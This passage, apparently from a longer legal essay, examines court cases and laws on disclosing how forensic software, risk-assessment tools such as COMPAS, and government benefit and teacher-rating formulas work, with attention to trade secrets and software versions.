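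Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021). The developer of STRmix, a rival program, complained that several briefs supporting Pickett also contained false statements about its product (STRmix, 2021).

### Does a criminal court need a trade-secret privilege?

The law professor Rebecca Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that courts should not recognise this privilege in criminal cases. In civil lawsuits between businesses, judges often let one side see the other's secrets under a protective order. A criminal defendant is much less likely to be a competitor, yet has more to lose. Wexler also notes that trade-secret law normally protects an owner against improper taking or use, not against every form of disclosure. A privilege would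 therefore give developers more protection in a criminal court than they have in the marketplace, and would encourage them to claim secrecy too often.

Developers reply that a leak of the code could destroy the value of years of work, and that reading code is a poor way to check a program's accuracy. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, has said that TrueAllele contains about 170,000 lines of code and that reading it at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. Developers argue that it is better to run the program on samples whose contributors are known and count its mistakes. In a later case, the State of New Jersey defended STRmix in a filing that said the volume of such testing "truly speaks for itself".

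This argument has some force. In *Chun*, the machine's accuracy on known solutions reassured the court about code that experts had struggled to understand. But such tests are evidence only about the version tested, under similar conditions. The New York laboratory had tested its program and then changed it. An article in The Champion (2018), a magazine for criminal defence lawyers, argues that experts need the source code, a working copy of the program and development records. They could then look for suspicious functions and test whether those functions matter.

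Experience with protective orders supports Wexler's position. *Declaration of Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews* (2021) reports that Adams examined both FST and STRmix under such orders in federal cases. Cryptographic proofs might one day let an expert check some facts about a program without reading its code, but they could not explain what an undisclosed function is for. A protective order takes more time and money than withholding the code, and the code could still leak. Even so, a developer that sells software for use in prosecutions can reasonably expect some scrutiny of it.

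### Face recognition and *State v. Arteaga*

In the DNA cases, prosecutors wanted to show the software's results to a jury. Police may instead use software to find a suspect and then build the case with other evidence. After a robbery in New Jersey in 2019, investigators sent an image from security footage to the New York police, whose face-recognition system returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked out his photograph.

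In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), the New Jersey appeals court held that Arteaga was entitled to information about the search. Its reasoning covered the program's identity, design, specifications and operation, and the database police had searched. The court relied partly on the prosecution's constitutional duty to disclose evidence that could help a defendant. The information might let Arteaga challenge the witnesses' identification or argue that somebody else committed the robbery.

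A program's identity and specifications should include its version if the developer has released several with different error rates. A defendant would need more than the version, however, because a poor image or an incomplete database can produce a false match with any version. The defendant would also want the names of the other people the program suggested, which could point to another suspect even if the defence never learned how the software worked.

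### Rule 707 and the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act

National rules could make access depend less on the particular judge. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, proposed Rule 707 in 2025. It would apply when a party offers, without an expert witness, machine output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The output would have to meet the reliability standards that Rule 702 already sets for expert testimony.

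The committee received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026), and decided in May 2026 not to advance the proposed rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee planned an October symposium on whether courts needed the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

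The revised text in the report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) would require reasonable notice that a party intends to use AI evidence and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system works. The text does not mention model versions. Under the accompanying note, judges would usually ask whether anyone had validated the process in similar circumstances, what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether the output is reproducible. A party would probably need to know the version to answer the last question.

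Even if courts adopted the rule, it would have little effect on cases like those above. Prosecutors usually present DNA software through an expert, so Rule 702 already applies. A face-recognition match that police use only as a lead never becomes evidence at trial. Most drunk-driving cases are in state courts, which have their own rules of evidence.

Representatives Mark Takano and Dwight Evans reintroduced the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act in the U.S. Congress in 2021 and again in 2024. The bill would have set up a federal programme to test forensic software and barred the use of trade-secret privileges to keep evidence from criminal defendants. Each report of a program's results would have had to name the version used, with the dates of its most recent changes and a record of what had changed, including bugs and how the developer dealt with them.

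The defence would also have received the source code and a working copy of that version, as well as earlier versions. An expert could then have run one sample through successive versions to see whether an update had changed the likelihood ratio. The entry *Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2024* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists the bill as defunct.

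## Loomis and risk scores in sentencing and prison, 2010 to 2026

Breath-test and DNA programs produce evidence of guilt, which defendants can challenge under the rules of evidence at trial. Judges choosing a sentence and parole boards deciding whether to release a prisoner can consult risk assessment tools, which score how likely a person is to reoffend. The rules of evidence often do not apply to these decisions. In the leading case, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that his risk score would have failed the reliability test for expert testimony. The Wisconsin Supreme Court did not address this argument because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing, so Loomis had to rely on due process.

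### Secret facts and secret calculations

Due process already gave defendants some protection against secrecy at sentencing. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), a judge had based a death sentence partly on a presentence report, a background report on the defendant, that contained information the lawyers had not seen. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality of the US Supreme Court, concluded that this denied the defendant due process because he had no opportunity to deny or explain the information. A Wisconsin appeals court later applied the same reasoning to lesser sentences, observing that nobody is better placed than the defendant to correct a presentence report.

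Both cases were about withheld facts. A risk score is calculated from facts, and a defendant may see all of them without learning how the calculation works.

Courts had begun to accept such scores by the time Loomis's case arose. In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court ruled unanimously that judges could consider results from the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a widely used risk and needs questionnaire, and from a screening test for substance abuse, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Justices say sentencing scores can be used*. The Indiana Office of Court Services (2010) quotes the holding that these instruments are "appropriate supplemental tools" at sentencing. A judge could use a score to decide how a person should serve a sentence, but could not treat it as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance or use it to set the sentence's total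 length.

### What Loomis and his judge could see

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to take them into account.

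The presentence report included an assessment by COMPAS, a tool Northpointe designed to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. COMPAS uses information from the person's criminal file and an interview. It scores the risks of misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending, each on a scale of one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. A separate part of the assessment covers needs such as housing and treatment for substance abuse.

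Wisconsin's corrections department warned in the presentence report that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should be incarcerated. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway, and the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. The two consecutive sentences totaled six years of confinement and five of supervision.

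Northpointe considered COMPAS a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighted the factors or calculated the scores. Loomis could see the bars and a list of 21 questions with the answers recorded for him, including twelve previous arrests and five or more returns to custody while on parole.

At a later hearing, a defence expert, David Thompson, testified that the judge had not known how COMPAS compared Loomis's history with that of other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge replied that the scores had only supported conclusions he had reached on other grounds, and that the sentence would have been exactly the same without them.

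### Why the court accepted the score

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated due process because he could not verify the accuracy of a secret calculation, the score described groups when he was entitled to an individualized sentence, and the program took his gender into account.

Loomis compared his position on accuracy to *Gardner*. The Wisconsin justices found the comparison imperfect, because Loomis and the judge had the same copy of the assessment. He could check the listed answers and present other information to show that the scores were wrong.

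On the second argument, the court partly agreed with him. COMPAS identifies groups likely to reoffend but cannot establish that a particular member will. According to the corrections department's own guidance, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision would get a medium or high score for violence even if they had never committed a violent offence. Staff were expected to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases. A sentence determined by the score would therefore raise due process problems, but the court thought a score considered alongside other factors could give the judge fuller information about the individual.

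The argument about gender was harder to assess, since the two sides could not agree on what COMPAS did with it.

### Can a defendant check a score by checking the answers?

The court's reasoning works when an answer listed in the report is wrong. If the report had listed twelve arrests when Loomis had eleven, he could have proved the error from public records. As in the lending example, the corrections department could then have corrected the entry and rerun the assessment without revealing the formula.

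Without a recalculation, Loomis could not have known whether the extra arrest had raised a risk score, for example from seven to eight, or left it unchanged. A judge who hears that one of 21 answers is slightly wrong has little reason to disregard the score unless someone can say how the error affected it.

The court also said Loomis could verify the score only "to the extent" that it rested on his answers and public records. The 21 listed questions concerned fixed facts, mostly his criminal history. According to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, the risk scales also made limited use of changeable factors such as criminal associates and substance abuse.

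Loomis needed the rule itself, and evidence that it worked for people like him, to find out whether the software contained a programming mistake, such as the one in New York City's DNA software, or whether Northpointe gave too much weight to a factor such as age. Even a complete and correct set of answers would not have revealed either problem.

The court also suggested challenging the score with other information. A defendant who has held a job for two years and stopped drinking can ask a judge to give the score less weight, but these facts do not show that the score is wrong. If 70 of every 100 people with a certain record reoffend, the tool can be accurate about the group and still give the same score to the 30 who do not.

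The best argument for the ruling is that COMPAS may have made no difference to Loomis's sentence. His lawyer accepted that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the tool. The judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. If he was right, a mistake in the software or in the choice of version was harmless. However, he said this after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and nobody can test his claim the way an expert with the right software can test a risk assessment, by changing one input and running it again.

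The *Loomis* majority did not discuss letting an expert examine the weights under a protective order, the solution the New Jersey appeals court adopted five years later in *Pickett*.

### Which COMPAS?

The name COMPAS covers several scales, each with its own way of combining the answers. The result also depends on the norm group, which is the group the tool compares the person with. A developer or a corrections department can replace the norm group, a process called re-norming, without changing the questions or the weights.

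Suppose a tool adds up a man's answers to get a score of 30 points. It then ranks him against 1,000 other people and reports which tenth of the group he falls into, from 1 to 10, with 10 as the riskiest.

| Comparison group | People with fewer than 30 points | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Men across the country | 720 of 1,000 | 8 |
| Men and women across the country | 810 of 1,000 | 9 |
| Men in his own state | 560 of 1,000 | 6 |

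The man's answers and the program's weights are the same in every row. If the corrections department treats scores of eight or more as high risk, he is high risk compared with the national norm group and medium risk compared with the local one. The norm group, like a lender's cut-off, can change while the formula's version number stays the same.

The dispute about gender was partly about the norm group. Wisconsin said it gave men and women the same assessment and then compared each person with others of the same gender. Loomis contended that COMPAS treated gender itself as a factor associated with crime. Both sides appeared to accept that men reoffend more often on average. If men also tend to have more points, comparing a man only with other men lowers his reported score, as in the first two rows of the table, while counting being male as a risk factor would raise it. The two methods could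 therefore have moved Loomis's score in opposite directions, and the court never established which one COMPAS used. It held that using gender made the tool more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his gender in sentencing him.

The justices relied on a Northpointe guide to explain how the scores worked, but the guide was dated March 2015, after the judge had sentenced Loomis. They did not establish in their opinion that the guide described the version that had scored him.

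The same problem affected the research on whether COMPAS worked. A 2007 review for California's prison department found no sound evidence that the tool predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. In a 2010 study for the department, researchers called COMPAS reliable, although only the general reoffending scale, and not the violence scale, met the conventional standard. A 2012 New York study found the recidivism scale satisfactory. ProPublica's 2016 analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida, found that the tool wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than it did white defendants, but Northpointe disputed this. Wisconsin had not completed its own validation study.

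These results do not necessarily conflict, since the populations differed and the tool may have too. As with the DNA software, a defendant can match a study to his own score only if the version is disclosed for both. For COMPAS, the norm group must also be disclosed for both.

### The warnings and the concurring opinions

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

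Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must now warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weights the factors and works out the scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
- the comparison is with a national sample, Wisconsin has not completed a validation study for its own population, and such tools need constant monitoring and re-norming;
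- the developer intended COMPAS for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

The court expected the list of warnings to change as new research appeared. A judge who reads it will learn that COMPAS may be wrong, but not whether it was wrong about the defendant. None of the warnings requires the report to identify the version or the date of the norms.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court was somewhat generous to the sentencing judge when it applied the limits to Loomis's case. The judge had named the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation, and a defendant who does not get probation normally goes to prison. The court nevertheless concluded that the judge had given COMPAS "little or no weight", relying on his later explanation and the other reasons he gave at sentencing.

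No justice dissented, but two wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack was concerned that the majority had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. Roggensack wrote that a judge may consider a COMPAS score along with other factors, but that relying on it for the sentence would violate due process. An appeals court can usually test which of the two a judge did only by reading the judge's own explanation.

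Justice Abrahamson wanted that explanation to go further, with judges required to evaluate on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the particular sentence. She also wrote that the justices had known little about COMPAS. At oral argument they repeatedly asked both sides how it worked, and got few answers. Abrahamson wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," but it had refused, without giving a reason, Northpointe's offer to file a brief about the tool's history and accuracy.

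This admission weakens the majority's view that Loomis had an adequate chance to challenge the score. The lawyers before the state's highest court could not explain the calculation, and a busy trial judge is unlikely to do better. On the other hand, Northpointe had a financial interest in the answer and might not have revealed the weights in a brief.

In his petition to the US Supreme Court, which *Weaponization of Trade Secret Law* (2024) cites, Loomis argued that the trial court had used the COMPAS assessment as a basis for imprisoning him. The Court declined to hear the case in 2017. Declining a case does not endorse the lower court's decision, so *Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts.

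### Parole in New York: *Flores v. Stanford*

In *Loomis*, the court relied heavily on the fact that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. A parole board also weighs several factors, but its rules can make a score harder to ignore. New York requires its board to consider a prisoner's COMPAS scores. If the board departs from a score when it refuses release, it must identify the scale and give a reason specific to that prisoner.

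Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) described a New York prisoner who had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction. He had trained service dogs for wounded veterans, volunteered in a youth programme and arranged a job and a place to live. In July 2016 the parole board denied him parole and said its decision might have been different if COMPAS had not ranked him high risk. Neither he nor the board knew how Northpointe had calculated the score.

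Other New York prisoners obtained part of the calculation through a lawsuit. In 2018, people serving potential life sentences for crimes committed before age 18 sued the members of the parole board. They argued that the Constitution entitled them to a meaningful chance of release based on their maturity and rehabilitation, and that COMPAS sometimes counted youth against them. One plaintiff, L'Mani Delima, was 26 and had been convicted at 13. The board had refused him parole three times, and he had a high risk score for violent felony.

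Northpointe was not a defendant, but it had to hand over documents in discovery. These confirmed that the risk scores used age but did not reveal its weight, so the plaintiffs could not show whether the tool penalised youth or by how much. They were in much the same position as Loomis, who knew many of the inputs but not how the program used them.

In February 2021, the court ordered Northpointe to also produce the norm group data and the regression models for the general and violent recidivism scales. The norm group data were records about offenders from several jurisdictions, which Northpointe used to build its models and to convert risk scores into the form that parole commissioners saw. The regression models were formulas that estimated how each input was related to an outcome, so they could show how a person's age changed the predicted risk.

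Only eight named lawyers for the plaintiffs and the defendants could examine the material. They could not show it to the prisoners or discuss it with them, and they needed Northpointe's consent or a court ruling before giving it to an expert. The plaintiffs chose Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist who had argued in published research that open models could predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. Northpointe objected that Rudin was a hostile critic who had tried to work out its algorithm and had said the company should be put out of business. It said that letting her see the documents would threaten its existence.

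In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected the objection. Magistrate Judge Judith McCarthy found some of Rudin's remarks troubling but noted that Rudin had never worked for a competitor and had sworn to obey the protective orders. She reasoned that if the secrets leaked, Northpointe's loss would be financial, and a court could usually remedy it with an injunction or damages. But denying their expert access to the documents would harm the plaintiffs, because their lawyers could not understand the models without technical help.

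McCarthy still imposed strict conditions. Northpointe would supply the documents on paper, and Rudin could not copy, scan or "manipulate" them or use the information in other work. At the end of the case, the plaintiffs' lawyers had to return the documents and Rudin had to destroy any notes.

Under these conditions Rudin could read the formulas and see how they used age. She could work out a few scores by hand, but the order gave the plaintiffs no convenient way to re-run decisions, analyse a large dataset or test the models on thousands of people. It also identified the models by scale rather than by version number. For someone like Delima, with several parole refusals, an expert would need to find out whether Northpointe had used the same models and norms each time.

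Northpointe argued that Delima was the only named plaintiff with a high score on the relevant scales. The board had refused the others despite their favourable scores, so the weight given to age was unlikely to explain those refusals. A better description of the software would not answer this argument. McCarthy still thought the models were relevant, because all the plaintiffs claimed that it was unconstitutional for the board to rely on a tool that worked in this way. That is an objection to the board's procedure, but a prisoner who wants to know why the board said no needs its actual reasons, which may have had nothing to do with COMPAS.

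The disclosure did not lead to a ruling on whether the scoring was lawful. In February 2023, the court told the parties to discuss a settlement and declined, for the time being, to let the plaintiffs represent all prisoners in their position. The case was in mediation that May, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Flores v. Stanford*, which still listed the lawsuit as ongoing in 2026.

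### Access to the completed assessment in Kansas

John Keith Walls obtained less technical information than the New York plaintiffs, but he could see it himself. He had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and state guidelines called for probation. He was rated high risk and high needs on an LSI-R assessment, which allowed the judge to place him under community corrections instead of the court's own probation officers. Walls objected that he had no history of violent crime and no alcohol or drug problem. When his lawyer asked for the assessment, Walls received only the cover page, which gave numerical scores for general topics.

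In *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals vacated Walls's sentence. The court held that both a state statute and due process entitled him to the complete assessment, including the questions, his answers and the points for each one. He had not asked for proprietary material, and the court excluded it from the order.

Loomis already had a list of answers, but not the points assigned to them. With both the answers and the points, Walls could identify a wrong answer and see how many points depended on it. He could not see why an answer is worth a certain number of points or whether the total predicts anything in Kansas.

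Kansas law also made the score a condition of the decision, since the judge could not have ordered community corrections without an LSI-R rating of at least moderate risk. In Wisconsin, the score was supposed to be one factor among several. The Kansas judges therefore had a stronger reason to insist on access. Their opinion was unpublished, so it has limited weight as precedent.

### Open formulas: Idaho and the federal prisons

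Idaho's legislature went further for pretrial release decisions, with a law requiring transparency in risk assessments that took effect on July 1, 2019. *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, describes the law as the first of its kind in any state.

Under the Idaho Code, the public may inspect, audit and test the documents and data that a developer used to build or validate a pretrial tool, along with ongoing records of its use and validation. If a court has considered a risk score, the defendant may review all the calculations and data behind it. A developer or user can't use trade secrecy to block discovery of the development and validation records in a criminal or civil case, according to LegalFix's *Section 19-1910* (2019).

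Idaho's law does not expressly require a version number. A defendant who has every step of the calculation can check the result without one, but may not be able to tell whether the public validation records cover the version that produced it. The law applies only to tools used for bail and pretrial release in Idaho, so it would not have helped Loomis at sentencing or Delima before the parole board.

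Under the First Step Act of 2018, the federal Bureau of Prisons assigns convicted prisoners to risk categories using PATTERN, a tool whose points and cut-offs the government publishes under version numbers. Eligible prisoners in the minimum and low categories can apply credits from work and rehabilitation programmes towards earlier release or a transfer out of prison, while those in higher categories generally need a warden's approval. After a 2021 review found errors in version 1.2, the government adopted version 1.3. A prisoner who has both scoring sheets and a record of the answers can calculate whether the change moved them into another category.

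## Formulas used by governments: benefits, teachers and public services, 2011 to 2025

People whose home care or teaching job depends on a formula have often had to sue to find out how it works, whereas federal prisoners can look up the points behind their PATTERN scores. In one respect these people have a stronger case than Loomis, whose judge could point to other reasons for the sentence. When a formula alone sets a benefit amount, the calculation is the government's entire reasoning. An agency that can't reconstruct that calculation can't give the reasons that due process requires, or show that the software applied the law rather than a programmer's misreading of it.

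### Citron's audit trails

The law professor Danielle Citron made an early version of this argument in *Technological Due Process* (2008). One of her main examples was the software Colorado used to decide who qualified for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other benefits. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. Some of these rules denied medical care to patients with breast or cervical cancer by imposing income and asset limits that no law had authorised.

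Citron argued that programmers who translate a policy into code can end up changing it, without the public notice an agency normally has to give before it changes a rule. She proposed an audit trail as a remedy, a record the software creates as it works. For each case, it would list the facts, the people who entered them and the rule the system applied at every step. The agency could use this record to write a notice with the true reasons, and a hearing officer could compare the recorded rules with the law.

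In Colorado, software applied an income limit to a cancer patient's case, although the law had no such limit. An audit trail showing that step would have revealed the mistake to anyone who knew the law, while a version number would not have. But once somebody finds a mistake like this, the agency needs to know which software releases contained it so that it can reopen the other cases they affected.

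Keeping such records costs money, which counts against requiring them under *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Citron argued that courts should look beyond the individual claimant, because correcting one rule in a program prevents the same error in every later case. Her proposal works best for rules written by hand. A machine-learning model may have no separate rule for an income limit, so its audit trail could record the inputs, the version and the output, but no step that a hearing officer could compare with a statute.

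### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for adults with developmental disabilities to live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. Once a year an assessor records each person's needs, and software called the budget tool turns the assessment into a budget that limits the services the person can receive. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the tool starts with a fixed sum, the "constant", and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer in the assessment. One woman's constant for 2011–12 was $24,476.75. The tool subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments for her other answers.

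In July 2011 Idaho changed the constant, variables and weights in its budget formula, and many budgets fell. Its notices gave only the new amount. The ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group that represented the participants, says the state called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets" and refused to disclose the formula. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a federal appeals court found the notices inadequate and left in place an order restoring the earlier budgets, according to a summary by the legal database Midpage.

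As in the lending example, the same record could now lead to a worse result. If the notice had identified a new version, participants whose needs had not changed could have guessed that the formula was the cause. They would have needed the amounts from both versions to find out which of their answers was now worth less money.

The state's third attempt at a better notice had boxes for the assessor to tick. One stated that the participant's answers had changed, another that the assessor had "observed or verified" this, and a third was for "other" reasons. No box was specifically for a change in the tool. Judge Lynn Winmill rejected the form in 2016 for a different reason. An assessor who relied on someone else's comments could tick the second box without explaining what those comments were.

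By then the participants' lawyers had examined the tool and found problems that would not have appeared in any notice. The state had started with 3,512 participant records but built the tool on only 733 of them, because the rest contained errors or lacked essential data. One record gave a budget of $24 million. Staff knew they should recalculate the tool every year but had not. The state itself estimated that the tool gave inadequate budgets to as many as 10% or 15% of participants. Until the state abolished the process for reconsidering budgets, staff had raised 62% of those they reconsidered.

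Winmill held that a tool this unreliable arbitrarily deprived people of their property and so violated due process. He ordered the state to plan how to improve the tool, test it regularly and define the vague "health and safety" standard used to decide many appeals. The state also had to ensure that each participant had a suitable representative for an appeal. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and a service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice. Disclosing the formula would have helped them little unless someone explained it.

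The participants also wanted to use a scoring booklet from one of the assessments at their appeal hearings. The state let them look at particular questions and answers but not copy them, and hearing officers refused to order the state to provide the booklet as evidence. The publisher argued that copying would cause it substantial losses and allow people to prepare their answers. Winmill weighed the *Mathews* factors and ruled for the participants, since a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. He thought a protective order, with access to only the necessary pages, would address most of the publisher's concerns.

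The two sides settled the dispute over access to the formula, giving participants and the public the right to inspect and copy the state's budget methods, models and tools, including past ones. Participants could then compare the July 2011 formula with the one before it, having previously had access to neither. Once they had the formula, they discovered that it was not based on sound data.

In a separate *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2016), the state promised to replace the tool and test the new one regularly. Until then, each participant would keep their highest budget since July 2011 unless the tool calculated a higher one. The state chose a new assessment, but the assessment's publisher refused to let participants see the user's manual. The ACLU of Idaho reported that Magistrate Judge Candy Dale ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process "defies logic and is antithetical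 to principles of due process".

The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start over. In its *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held the state in contempt for missing its June 2022 deadline, but did not blame it for choosing a secret assessment. A working group that included the participants' own lawyers had reviewed the options, and apparently nobody had thought to ask whether the manual could be made public. The ACLU of Idaho's page *K.W. v. Armstrong*, updated in November 2025, reports that the state had not yet implemented a fair replacement.

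### Arkansas's care hours

Arkansas also used Medicaid money to help people with severe physical disabilities live at home. For about 17 years, nurses had used their judgement to decide how many hours of help each person needed with tasks such as eating and bathing. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm that sorted people into tiers, each with a fixed number of hours. The people who sued had lost an average of 43% of their hours, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. They reported going without food, lying in soiled clothing and missing treatments, according to Midpage's summary of the case.

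Their lawyers won by showing that the state had not given proper public notice of the algorithm, so they didn't have to prove it was wrong. Arkansas law requires an agency to notify the public before it adopts a rule, and the notice for the new care programme had not mentioned the change of method. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the plaintiffs, because they were likely to win on this point and money could not make up for the harm. In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled that the notice had failed to convey the nature and significance of the change. His ruling barred the Arkansas Department of Human Services from using the algorithm for anyone in the state until it adopted a proper rule. The department has published its own account of the ruling.

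The department immediately passed an emergency rule, without public notice, that let it keep using the algorithm. Griffen held the department in contempt, but the state supreme court reversed that ruling five to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in April 2019. By then, Griffen had lifted the ban because the department had held five public hearings and adopted a permanent rule. The department switched to another method in January 2019.

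In *Ledgerwood*, the department had not adopted its algorithm through a lawful rulemaking. Disclosing a version number, or even the formula, to one beneficiary would not have fixed that, because the public has to learn of a rule in time to object to it. Because the defect was procedural, the plaintiffs' victory was limited. The department could lawfully bring back the same algorithm once it followed the correct procedure.

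However, the news organisation The Markup (2020) reported that advocates discovered errors in the algorithm during litigation. The vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of care for hundreds of people. Public hearings could easily miss such a mistake because they examine the agency's description of the rule, not the code. An expert could have found it by calculating one patient's hours from the written rule and comparing them with the software's result, a check that Citron's audit trail would have made routine.

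### Houston's teacher scores

Unlike the agencies in Idaho and Arkansas, the Houston school district did not have access to the formula it used. From 2011 to 2015 it rated many of its teachers partly on their students' progress in standardised tests. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with software called EVAAS and kept the code and much of the method secret from both the teachers and the district. The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, according to Education Week (2017).

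The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) explains that EVAAS compared the average progress of a teacher's students with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A score below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. With a standard error of 2, a raw score of −3.98 gives −1.99, which is "below" average, while −4.02 gives −2.01, which is "well below". One of the union's experts saw no meaningful difference between two such teachers.

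The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it added low scores to its list of reasons for not renewing a contract. It argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider, much as Wisconsin had argued about COMPAS. Given these policies, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith found it hard to believe that a hearing officer could freely ignore the score.

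Smith defined an accurate score as one that SAS had calculated according to its own method, from the right data, on properly tested software. He did not address whether the method was good. Even by this limited standard, no teacher could check a score. The district admitted that it did not audit the scores and that any attempt by a teacher to replicate one would fail. The union's expert had also been unable to replicate the scores, despite having much more access to the code than a teacher would have.

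Access to the code would not have been enough to verify a teacher's score, because each score depended on the test results of other teachers' students. The district told teachers that it could not correct one teacher's data without re-running the analysis for everyone, which would cost money and might change other teachers' scores. Smith concluded that a teacher would need the data behind all of the scores to verify one of them. Houston's teachers lacked the formula, the code and the data, so they could not have used a version number to check their scores. An expert who obtained everything else, however, would have needed the right version to reproduce a score.

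Smith relied on a case in which the government had dismissed two air traffic controllers over urine tests and the samples were then destroyed. An appeals court had held that due process entitled the controllers to test the samples themselves, and that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute. The district replied that due process did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. Smith agreed that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but held that in that case the proper remedy was to "overturn the policy".

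Smith's approach differs from that in *Pickett*, where the New Jersey judges ordered access to the code under a protective order. A public employer has other ways to assess its staff, so it can replace a secret score more easily than prosecutors can replace DNA evidence. Smith's approach also spares teachers the cost of hiring experts to read code.

Smith let the teachers' procedural claim go to trial, so his opinion was not a final judgment. He dismissed the other claims, including the claim that the scores were irrational, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The district settled later in 2017 and agreed not to use the scores to terminate teachers' contracts as long as nobody could verify them. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended the practice in Houston because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

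### The four items in French law

In each of these cases people had to sue before a court decided what they were entitled to know. France has written an answer into its administrative code. Under the Digital Republic Act of 2016, a public body that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must mention this in the decision. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision that omits the notice has been void. A decree of March 2017 lists four items that the body must then supply on request, in a form the person can understand. If a French public lender had used version 2 of the program in the worked example, it would owe the refused applicant something like this:

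| Item in the decree | In the lending example |
|---|---|
| How, and how much, the algorithm contributed to the decision | The program refused the application and no official reviewed it |
| The data it processed and where they came from | Two late payments, from a credit file; three years in the job, from the application form |
| The parameters and, where relevant, their weights, as applied to the person's situation | 60 to start, −8 for each late payment, +4 for each year in the job, and a cut-off of 58 |
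| The operations it carried out | 60 − 16 + 12 = 56, which is below 58 |

The list does not include the version number, and this applicant would not need it to check the result. The third item covers the weights applied to the applicant's own situation, so the lender would have to know which version it used and could not just hand over its current formula. The applicant would still not learn that version 1 used a weight of 6.

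The right has a large exception, since the public body may withhold anything that the law protects as secret. France's Constitutional Council limited the effect of that exception in June 2018, in decision 2018-765 DC. Senators had challenged a bill that made it easier for public bodies to decide cases by algorithm alone. They feared that a self-learning system would end up applying rules that nobody had approved. The Council upheld the bill with conditions. A public body may not use an algorithm as the sole basis for a decision if it cannot explain how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret. Anyone who appeals to the body must also get a new decision that does not rest on the algorithm alone.

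The Council added that the body in charge must control the algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain in detail how it was applied to the person concerned. Public bodies therefore may not rely solely on a system that can revise its own rules without their control and approval.

A public body can still use machine learning by training a model, freezing it, testing it and approving it for use, then doing the same with the next one. In effect the Council requires fixed model versions, though it never mentions version numbers. The restriction applies only when a public body relies solely on the algorithm, so it may be able to use a system that keeps changing if an official signs off each result.

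### Italy's teacher postings

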